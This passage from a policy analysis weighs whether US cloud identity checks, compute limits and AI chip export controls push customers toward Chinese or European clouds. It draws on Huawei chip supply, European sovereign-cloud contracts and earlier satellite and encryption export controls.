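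The claim about monitoring is doubtful, because cloud providers normally cannot see what a customer is training, and a Malaysian operator would have little reason to tell the US government even if it could. The claim that the US could cut laboratories off is more convincing, and the administration has now used that power. Whether it was wise to do so depends on what the laboratories can get instead.

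So far, two of the best-known Chinese laboratories seem to have few alternatives. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, the Asia bureau chief of The Information, discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot have more money than they can spend on computing power. If Chinese clouds had large clusters to spare, these two companies would probably be among the first to rent them.

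## Could Chinese clouds serve the customers who leave?

If Chinese AI laboratories cannot find enough chips at home, a foreign customer who wants to rent thousands from a Chinese cloud will probably struggle too. But most foreign customers don't need thousands of chips. The Portuguese dental-software company needs a few servers, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have rented those to customers outside China for years.

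### Ordinary cloud services

Alibaba Cloud (2026), citing the research firm Gartner, announced that Alibaba had 22.5 percent of infrastructure-as-a-service revenue in Asia-Pacific in 2025, up from 20.8 percent in 2024. It was the largest provider in the region and the fourth largest in the world.

The regional figure presumably includes China, where Alibaba had 32.8 percent of the market, according to China Innovation Watch. Alibaba's share in the rest of Asia-Pacific therefore depends on how much of the region's revenue comes from China. That share is about 12 percent if China accounts for half of the revenue and about 2 percent if it accounts for two thirds.

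Huawei and Tencent are harder to assess because public figures on them mostly cover China. Compare the Cloud's *China's cloud market hits $14.7bn quarter* reports that Huawei held 17 percent of the Chinese market in late 2025 and Tencent about 10 percent. Huawei said its public cloud revenue outside China grew by more than 50 percent in 2024, according to Fierce Network's *China’s cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe*. Without a starting figure, that growth rate shows only that Huawei is finding foreign customers.

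All three companies have data centers on other continents or are building them. Alibaba opened cloud regions in South Africa and Mozambique in 2023, and Huawei opened one in Egypt in 2024, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. In Europe, Huawei planned to open a third group of data centers in Ireland in early 2026, SpaceDaily reports, and Tencent plans a new one in Frankfurt. ABI Research's *International Expansion a Key Focus for Chinese Cloud Providers* described Alibaba's 2024 plans for a first region in Mexico and more sites in Malaysia, Thailand, South Korea and the Philippines.

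Huawei's Irish site could easily host the dental company's appointment software. Ordinary servers use general-purpose processors, which the AI chip limits don't cover. The US has restricted most sales to Huawei since 2019, but Huawei designs its own server processors. So the supply premise is true for ordinary customers. But Portuguese dentists might not want their patients' records on a Chinese company's servers, and a customer who only wants to avoid an American identity form can choose a European host instead.

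### Showing a passport to Alibaba

Customers who leave a US cloud to avoid identity checks may face them at a Chinese one. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access and domain registration. Chinese clouds apply "real-name" checks to foreigners who rent servers in mainland China, asking for a passport or company registration.

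Those checks depend on where the servers are. A customer who picks Alibaba's Singapore region can generally sign up with an email address, a telephone number and a payment card, much as they would with an American cloud today. If the 2024 proposal had taken effect, signing up for the Singapore region would have been easier than signing up for Amazon's cloud. A customer who needed servers inside China would still have faced identity checks after switching.

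Customers who rent H200s from a Chinese cloud could also face the identity checks that the US government attached to sales of those chips in January 2026.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, according to The Decoder. The research group Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026, when it expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips.

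The 2026 figure may be somewhat high. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned in 2025 to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies the next year. Huawei's 910C and 950 chips each contain two processor dies (single pieces of silicon), so the plan came to about 800,000 chips. But Epoch AI's estimate agrees with a later Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

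Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At the start of the year, its 950PR cost around 60,000 yuan (about $9,000) and its 910C around 90,000 yuan (about $13,000), TrendForce reports. At those prices, $12 billion would pay for roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million chips. Huawei may also keep some chips for its own cloud, which would not show up as sales.

Chip counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's because Huawei's chips are slower. The Ascend 950 does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI adds up the total processing performance of each company's chips and expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's,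 or about 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates that most favor Huawei.

The gap is smaller for running finished models than for training them. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. The better version of the new chip, the 950DT, has about the same memory speed as an H100. If it sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers the same memory speed per dollar as a $40,000 B300. A foreign bank that wants to run a chatbot might therefore find Huawei's chips good enough.

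Chinese clouds would suit an AI laboratory much less well. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete the run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's, so customers probably get less performance from the chips than the published speeds suggest.

Huawei is trying to make up for slower chips by linking thousands of them into one system, much as Oracle's Ken Glueck suggested. But the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026) reports that Huawei recently cut the planned size of its next large system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts attributed to limited manufacturing capacity and memory. These limits make it difficult for Huawei to compensate by using more chips.

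### Memory, and buyers at home

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. US controls cut off Chinese buyers in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by where the memory comes from:

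| Chip | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Fewer than one in six of these chips would use HBM made in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has reportedly started making a more advanced type of HBM on a small scale and plans to expand in 2027, according to TrendForce.

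Sources disagree about whether memory is the only serious bottleneck. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, would soon have enough capacity. But Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has since said that China's advanced chip factories cannot supply chips for both phones and AI, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the company's chip supply falls far short of demand in China and that it does not currently plan a full expansion abroad. His statement is unusually good evidence of a shortage, because companies rarely tell customers that they can't meet demand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT chip by 60 percent.

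DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia. That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, though DeepSeek may not receive them all in one year. Chinese companies would readily buy any chips that Huawei sends abroad.

### Who has bought them abroad?

By late August 2026, Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. No confirmed delivery has followed in the reports since then, although Huawei could have shipped some quietly. The known attempts are small:

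| Place and date | Chips | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf states and Southeast Asia, 2025 | A couple of thousand of Huawei's second-best model | Huawei approached buyers but completed no deal |
| Malaysia, May 2025 | 3,000 | A deputy minister announced the plan, and her office soon withdrew the statement |
| Latin America, June 2026 | Ascend 950s, number not given | Huawei said it was studying their use in its own cloud |
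| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 | Huawei submitted a bid, and Egypt then announced a data center using Nvidia technology |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | Ascend 910Cs, number not given | The government was considering them and had announced no decision |

Huawei's Egyptian bid offered 1,408 of its newest chips for training and 600 more, possibly of an older type, for running finished models. On paper, these equal at most about 1,000 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an Egyptian buyer could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a license, so Huawei's whole offer was smaller than what Washington had treated as a small order.

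The State Department tried to put together a competing offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt AI data center based on Nvidia technology soon after President Xi Jinping visited Cairo on 1 September. At $25,000 per H100, $1 billion would buy at most 40,000 chips, which would use about a quarter of the planned power, so the price presumably covers only the building or a first phase.

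It is unclear whether Huawei could still win a smaller contract in Egypt. But the episode suggests that American diplomacy, as well as American rules, affects these choices. It also fits Lee's finding that Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mostly small or with undisclosed terms. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with the facial-recognition company SenseTime. Much of the activity concerns surveillance and "smart cities".

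Malaysia is Huawei's best prospect for a real success. Its government is considering Huawei's 910C chip for a $494 million AI project that would keep sensitive data inside the country. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia would run it. If Malaysia chooses the 910C, its government would be the first outside China known to pick Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) describes the country as leaning toward Huawei.

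At the latest Chinese price of about 110,000 yuan ($16,000) per chip, the entire budget would buy around 30,000 chips. The real number must be lower, because the budget also has to cover buildings, power and staff. But even 5,000 chips would be very useful to a government that wants to run models on its own records. Huawei doesn't need to match Nvidia's output to win a few customers like this, and Beijing may be willing to spare the chips for political reasons.

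A Malaysian purchase would therefore support the premise that Chinese clouds can supply government projects of modest size. It would be weaker evidence that US rules caused the switch, because Malaysia was considering Huawei more than two months before the November 2026 rule took effect and wanted greater control over its data. The government may also have had the January 2025 limits in mind, though.

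Even Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in Latin America, would not say when it might offer the Ascend 950 there, because the chips were still in the early stages of deployment in China (interview in Patrick (2026), *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). A Brazilian company that moved its website to Huawei Cloud in June 2026 would have found plenty of ordinary servers, but not Huawei's newest AI chips.

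### American chips in Chinese clouds

Alibaba or Tencent could avoid Huawei's shortage by putting Nvidia chips in their foreign data centers, but a supplier needs a license to send Alibaba advanced chips, whether they go to Frankfurt or Hangzhou.

Chinese companies could get around this by renting chips from local operators until the November 2026 rule restricted large rentals. Suppose Alibaba Cloud wants to rent 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator to serve Indonesian banks, which are lawful customers with no Chinese owners. The operator would be providing the computing power to Alibaba, so the operator's supplier would seem to need a license. American rules would then limit what Alibaba could offer the banks, even if they had left Amazon to escape those rules.

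There is no public count of the US-designed chips that Chinese clouds already use abroad, and leases through subsidiaries would make it hard for outsiders to produce one. At home, a limited supply of advanced chips held back Tencent Cloud's growth in late 2025, according to SpaceDaily.

A foreign government that buys Ascend chips may not escape US rules either. In May 2025 BIS warned that using them anywhere could violate American export controls, because their manufacture probably involved US technology. Investigators who took apart a 910C, the Ascend chip Malaysia is considering, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, according to Epoch AI. BIS might never punish a Malaysian state company for using the chips, but the company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility.

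### Chinese models on American clouds

Some customers want Chinese AI because the models are cheap and capable, but they can run many of these models on American clouds. Microsoft and Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud customers within two weeks of its release in January 2025.

A customer who runs DeepSeek's R1 model on Amazon's cloud pays Amazon and normally pays DeepSeek nothing. The popularity of Chinese models can therefore bring business to American clouds.

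This could change if Chinese developers built models that ran well only on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has adapted its software to Ascend, but its new tools let programmers use the same code on Huawei and Nvidia hardware, according to Huxiu. That makes it easier to switch between the two in either direction.

### Did Nvidia's lost sales build Huawei?

Opponents of the rules can reply that Huawei's shortage is temporary, and that every sale American companies lose helps pay for a Chinese substitute that will compete with them later. Nvidia's business in China is the closest precedent.

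Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the chip controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). He has also said that Nvidia has now "dropped to zero" there, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang wants looser controls, so he has an interest in making the fall look steep. Zero is a slight exaggeration, because Nvidia still had some licensed H200 sales to China in the quarter that ended in July 2026. They made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data center revenue, which could still be several hundred million dollars.

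The fall also came later than this comparison suggests. The United States first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, but Nvidia's total sales in China, including Hong Kong and products other than AI chips, later rose sharply:

| Year ending in January | Nvidia's sales in China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion |

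Nvidia managed this with deliberately weakened chips such as the H20, which stayed under the export thresholds. Two years after the first controls, many Chinese companies were evidently still willing to buy them.

In April 2025 Washington began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then relented that summer. Asia Times reported that by September Beijing had decided to block Chinese companies from using Nvidia processors. When President Trump later agreed to H200 sales, the Chinese government was already steering buyers toward domestic chips.

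The H200 sales help to separate the effects of American and Chinese policy. According to Huxiu, Nvidia did not sell all the H200s it had permission to export. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, so they would surely have bought the rest if American controls had been the only obstacle. Beijing's pressure is the most likely reason they did not, although the American conditions on the sales may also have deterred some buyers.

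Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips before the controls began. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, called for more domestic semiconductors. But Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia for years, so the policy alone had not changed much. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to switch to domestic chips, because relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off had become a risk.

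Eric Xu said in 2025 that the restrictions had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and software developers. The controls probably sped up Huawei's growth, and Beijing then protected it from competition.

This precedent is less worrying for cloud rules than it first appears. The chip controls helped Huawei in an enormous home market where the government could tell companies what to buy. An Indonesian bank that leaves Amazon doesn't give Huawei a market like that. Huawei can also already sell nearly every AI chip it makes, so an extra foreign customer mostly takes chips from a Chinese one and adds little to Huawei's revenue.

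More money would not quickly fix the shortage either, because Huawei mainly lacks memory and advanced manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply it. This would cost more than $40 billion and still leave Huawei's output at about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The reply is stronger for 2030 and beyond. Epoch AI roughly calculates that Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030 if Chinese memory production grows very quickly. That is more than half of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026, though Nvidia would probably be making far more by 2030. Huawei could then supply a great many foreign clouds, provided that Chinese companies did not want all the chips themselves.

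## Are customers leaving for European and domestic clouds, and why?

European governments have begun to buy from European clouds because they fear depending on Washington, but the change is still too small to show in the market figures. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) estimates that European providers' share of their home market fell by about half between 2017 and 2022 and has held steady since. The 2021 figures below come from an earlier Synergy estimate, reported in Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*.

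| Period | European providers | Amazon, Microsoft and Google |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 29% | Not given |
| Second quarter of 2021 | Under 16% | 69% |
| 2022 | 15% | Not given |
| Mid-2025 | About 15% | 70% |

Smaller US and Asian companies have the rest. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 percent each.

European cloud providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. If they had kept their 29 percent share, they would have earned about €17.7 billion in 2024 instead of about €9.2 billion.

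Nearly all of the fall in European providers' market share came before the US government restricted AI chips in October 2022 and proposed identity checks in January 2024. Their share did not rise in 2024 or 2025, as it should have if either policy had sent large numbers of European customers to local clouds. Synergy's estimates vary too much to rule out smaller losses for US providers. TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* reports an earlier edition of the estimates that gave European providers 13 percent. Synergy expected the market to reach about €76 billion in 2025, so two percentage points are worth about €1.5 billion a year.

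The series also ends in mid-2025, before most of the contracts described below. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) repeats the 29 and 15 percent figures and describes the share as stagnant since 2022, but it probably relies on Synergy's data rather than a separate measurement.

The three big American clouds are still gaining market share worldwide. Their combined share rose from 61 to 63 percent in the two years to the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*, and *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) put it at 67 percent. But AI spending could hide a loss in Europe. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026), an article in a German trade magazine, makes this point about American sellers of storage and other infrastructure. Reliable European figures for these sellers are mostly missing, and the AI boom is mainly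 in the United States.

### The contracts so far

A sovereign cloud is a service that keeps data and operations under one country's or region's control. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four sovereign-cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026). Post Telecom of Luxembourg, Proximus of Belgium, StackIT of Germany and Scaleway of France lead the winning groups.

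If the Commission spends the full amount, that comes to €30 million a year, or about 0.04 percent of the European market in 2025. Raising European providers' share by one percentage point would take about 25 such contracts.

The Dutch government signed a framework agreement with StackIT the same month and said the deal would reduce dependence on non-European suppliers and strengthen digital resilience. Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal bodies and Germany's public broadcasters have put sovereignty requirements into recent tenders because they want to depend less on any single provider and on foreign jurisdictions.

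These buyers may still use an American cloud. A ministry can store sensitive files with StackIT and keep Microsoft for email and documents. A framework agreement may also bring in little money at first, because it usually sets the terms for later orders.

Sellers report much faster growth. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) says demand for Nextcloud, a German maker of file-sharing and office software, has risen fivefold since President Trump's second term began. T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services arm, reports that demand for its sovereign clouds has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. Both companies benefit from the impression that customers are leaving, and neither increase is given in euros. Deutsche Telekom's whole cloud business had only 2 percent of the European market in 2024, so its sovereign services probably started from a small base.

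### American courts and American orders

European buyers fear that US authorities will read the data they store in American clouds and, separately, that the US government will cut off their service.

The first fear comes partly from the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. Storing files in Frankfurt therefore doesn't protect them from a US warrant if Amazon controls the server. Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys, because the provider can then hand over only scrambled data. This works well for stored files, but a server normally has to decrypt data to process it.

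The Schrems II judgment created a separate legal problem. In July 2020, the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, because US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. A European company could therefore break EU privacy law by using an American cloud, even if no US agency ever looked at its data. The EU and the United States have since agreed on a replacement, but the European Commission says the new agreement does not settle wider concerns about depending on foreign providers.

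Fear of a cutoff has become more prominent since Trump returned to office. According to IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Reuters article, T-Systems' chief sovereignty officer mentioned two causes: the International Criminal Court had temporarily lost access to Microsoft services, and the United States had restricted exports of some AI models. Microsoft has denied ever suspending its services to the court.

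In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models marks*), presumably because it could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough to block only foreign nationals. Better identity checks would have let American users keep their access, but would also have made it easier to shut out Europeans.

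In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) considers those fears overblown. He describes the order as a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and notes that the shutoff was brief. But a hospital choosing a cloud for ten years may worry as much about a hasty shutoff as a hostile one.

Ordinary outages have also made buyers nervous about relying on a few large companies. That worry is unrelated to US policy, and a customer who relied on a single European provider could have the same problem.

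The role of price is harder to assess. Some European hosts rent basic servers very cheaply, so a small business might choose one without thinking about sovereignty. Larger customers often want databases, AI tools and other services that European clouds may not offer, which Le Monde Informatique gives as one reason for the American companies' lead. The governments that explained their sovereign contracts cited dependence and resilience, not savings.

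### When the customer has no choice

Sometimes the customer's own government makes the decision. France's SecNumCloud, a security certification for clouds that handle sensitive data, sets technical requirements and also limits non-European ownership. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 percent of the provider, and all such shareholders together no more than 39 percent. Amazon's wholly owned French subsidiary therefore cannot qualify, however secure it is.

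ITIF, which generally opposes restrictions on American technology companies abroad, calls these rules discriminatory and the threat of US access "hypothetical". Its criticism still matters for the customer-diversion argument, because a French agency required to buy a certified service would avoid Amazon even if the US government dropped every identity check and compute limit.

Banks have more freedom, but European rules on operational resilience make them look closely at their technology suppliers. A bank may therefore add a second cloud simply to show its regulator that it could survive losing the first.

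### A second CLOUD Act?

In its 2024 filing, ITIF warned that the proposed reports on foreign AI training could become the "CLOUD Act of AI reporting". Developers might see the reports as a threat to their trade secrets, and foreign governments could use them to justify new restrictions on American companies. ITIF also expected the EU to "inevitably act" against the identity checks.

The reports would have been more intrusive than the CLOUD Act in one way. Most cloud customers will never be the subject of a US warrant, but a provider would have had to report every qualifying training run, even if nobody suspected the customer of anything. However, the reports would have covered far fewer customers, and the provider would not have handed over the model or the data.

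The CLOUD Act's history supports only part of ITIF's prediction. Congress passed it in March 2018, and France did tighten its certification rules. But European providers kept losing market share for the next four years, even after Schrems II. American clouds might have grown faster without these disputes, but distrust of US law did not stop most European customers from buying from them. Under a second CLOUD Act, American companies might similarly have lost some government contracts without much effect on their ordinary business.

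The stated reasons for the recent contracts and tenders include neither the AI reports nor the identity checks. The European Commission cites foreign laws that require access to data and the risk that "unilateral decisions" abroad could disrupt services. The News International mentions Trump's return, restrictions on access to some technologies, and cloud outages.

These are official justifications and press summaries rather than customer surveys, and few people would give a rule that never applied to them as a reason for switching. But European clouds have a strong incentive to advertise any US rule that worries their customers. The executives quoted in November 2026 talked about legal jurisdiction, encryption keys and sudden shutoffs, and they would probably have mentioned US identity checks if those had been bringing them business.

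The evidence about export controls is better. Reiners says controls on AI chips under both Biden and Trump have "fueled support to de-risk from the US". This is one analyst's judgment about European politics, not a measure of how many customers left. But together with the T-Systems executive's remark about AI models, it suggests American limits on technology can make Europeans want other suppliers. ITIF may have been right that US rules on AI would increase distrust, but Europeans now seem to worry more about losing access than about being reported to Washington.

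### Where could they rent an AI cluster?

European hosts can easily serve an ordinary business, but few can rent out thousands of linked AI chips. The European Commission says that a shortage of data centers forces European companies to run important work on large foreign clouds, and it wants to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years.

American cloud companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, according to Synergy Research Group. That is more than European providers earned there in all of 2024. The European industry is also fragmented. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) covers 66 suppliers. If they had split European providers' 2024 revenue equally, each would have earned about €140 million. That would buy roughly 6,400 H100s if a supplier spent nothing on buildings, power or staff.

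Europe has some large AI machines. JUPITER, a public supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months. But scientists across Europe share it, so a company cannot simply rent all of it for that long. The EU also plans "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

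The Gulf states have the money and electricity to build on a similar scale, but they need US permission to buy the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Each allowance equals about 130,000 H100s in total processing performance, enough to train a very large model in about a month. American companies also help run these sites. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, agreed to operate a large cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi.

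By late 2025, India's government had arranged subsidized access to about 38,000 AI chips, most of them American designs. The chips belong to several providers, so a start-up can rent a few hundred, but nobody can use all 38,000 as one cluster.

A customer who leaves Amazon for any of these providers therefore still depends on American chips. In 2026 the EU asked Washington to guarantee its future access to advanced chips and AI models. Reiners recounts that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, came home without a promise.

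A local cloud still offers some protection. The US government can stop the next shipment of Nvidia chips to France, but it cannot easily switch off the chips already there. A French company that relies on an American cloud account or a hosted American model could lose access overnight. If it used a local cloud, the existing machines would keep working while it looked for another supplier.

The same company might run a Chinese model on those machines. Reiners thinks Europeans may find freely downloadable Chinese models irresistible, so American AI developers could lose business without any of it going to a Chinese cloud.

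### American clouds with European owners

American companies are trying to keep worried customers by selling sovereign clouds of their own. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. It keeps customers' data in the EU and has separate European management. This setup should make the service less vulnerable to problems elsewhere in Amazon's network. But Amazon owns the service, so the CLOUD Act may still apply.

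Google and Microsoft have gone further in France by licensing their technology to companies under European control. The defense company Thales is the majority owner of S3NS, its joint venture with Google. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's software. A US court would find it harder to demand data from these companies, because the American partner does not control them. But they still need software updates from the United States, so an export ban could eventually make their services hard to maintain.

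S3NS won a place in the Commission's €180 million project because of its SecNumCloud certification, according to IT之家. Some of the money in Europe's best-known sovereign-cloud purchase may therefore reach Google. S3NS also makes market shares harder to interpret. If analysts count it as a European provider, a customer who moves there from Google Cloud will look like a loss for the United States, although Google may still be paid for the technology.

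The 2024 proposal did not count foreign subsidiaries as US providers, so a customer could perhaps have avoided its identity checks by moving to a service like Amazon's European cloud.

### Europe's next cloud law

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliament's research service updated its briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (EPRS, 2026). The Parliament and the national governments both have to approve the act.

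The European Commission's draft would create four levels of sovereignty for clouds that serve the public sector. Each member state would assess its public services and decide which level they need, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. A town library's website might need much less protection than a police database. Foreign providers could qualify even for the third level if the Commission approved their country and they met further conditions. The US government's conduct could influence that approval, so American clouds might lose public contracts because of a new US reporting rule even if no customer objected to it.

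*The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), from the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, predicts that these levels will be a central political fight. The trade group CCIA, which represents large American technology companies, has already called the proposal discriminatory in Peters (2026), *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Some supporters of European clouds have the opposite complaint. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) argue that the draft is more likely to preserve the status quo, and they criticize, among other things, a legal test that depends on whether a service helps to preserve "public order".

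Two other efforts are unfinished. The EU has worked for years on a common security certification for clouds, but had not adopted it when the Commission made its proposal. In November 2025, the Commission opened three investigations into the cloud market under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. In two of them, it will decide whether particular cloud providers should face the law's stricter obligations.

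The EU's Data Act already requires providers to make switching easier. If it works, more customers may leave American clouds in the next few years for reasons they have had since 2018. Researchers would then have to avoid blaming a new US identity check for departures that the Data Act had made easier.

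## What happened to customers under comparable rules?

No US identity check or worldwide compute limit has stayed in force long enough to show whether cloud customers would leave over it. Older US rules on satellites, encryption software and armed drones provide better evidence, because foreign buyers had years to decide whether to accept them. Foreign customers also had a reason to leave American clouds in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how the agency obtained data from US internet companies.

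### Satellites on the munitions list

The United States has regulated commercial satellites as weapons for most of the time since 1976. In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's lighter export rules. The US government then accused two American companies, Hughes and Loral, of helping Chinese engineers work out why rockets carrying American satellites had failed. The same knowledge could have improved China's missiles, so Congress put satellites back on the munitions list from March 1999. Satellite makers again had to follow the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), so they needed more licenses and found it harder to work with foreign engineers.

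Space companies blamed the change for lost business. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) cites a 2007 study, led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, in which they reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to licensing problems from 2003 to 2006. That was about 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales at the time. The companies wanted lighter rules, so they had a reason to blame licensing for sales they might have lost anyway.

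American satellite manufacturers' share of the world market fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 41 percent in 2005, according to industry figures in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). The Space Review uses a different series, in which the share fell from 83 to 50 percent, and attributes a significant part of the decline, but not all of it, to the export rules. In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), the trade lobbyist William Reinsch called this "market share that is permanently lost".

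Reinsch was wrong. The US share was already returning to its old level by 2009, and in 2013 it reached 69 percent, higher than before the 1999 change. This recovery happened while satellites were still on the munitions list, where they stayed until November 2014.

Hoffner attributes much of the temporary fall to the collapse of the telecommunications boom. The satellite telephone companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled a large constellation. These were American customers, so losing their orders could lower American manufacturers' share of the world market even if no foreign buyer switched.

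The figures are harder to interpret because the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Many of the satellites launched in 1996–98 were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. American companies had a large share under ITAR both before and after the fall. But many satellites launched in 2003–05 were ordered after the 1999 change, so the rules may well have contributed to the fall.

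The French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and the first was launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the line by 2013, after US investigators found that its most profitable ITAR-free model contained parts from several American suppliers that had neglected to get licenses. A French cloud that runs on Nvidia chips has a similar problem, because it also depends on American parts, though it does so openly.

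Chinese satellite operators did switch suppliers. After 1999, none chose a satellite subject to the US rules, and The Space Review reports that they bought European ones instead. China was also the main market for the ITAR-free models. When Congress relaxed the controls in 2014, it kept the ban on sales to China. The clearest loss was therefore among the customers Congress most wanted to restrict, and the same would be true under the November 2026 remote access rule.

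### Encryption software

In the early 1990s the United States also treated most encryption as a weapon under its export controls. Companies could generally export only products with short keys. A key is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, and a short one is easier to guess, so American companies often had to offer foreigners a weaker product than they sold at home.

Foreign companies had little trouble making stronger encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States as of May 1999, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones. Some foreign sellers told customers that American products came with red tape and weak protection.

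The German company Brokat is the best example of a real loss. It offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and within about four years it had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than 10 percent of its revenue. Once the banks were customers, Brokat sold them other software too, so American companies lost more than encryption sales because of the rule.

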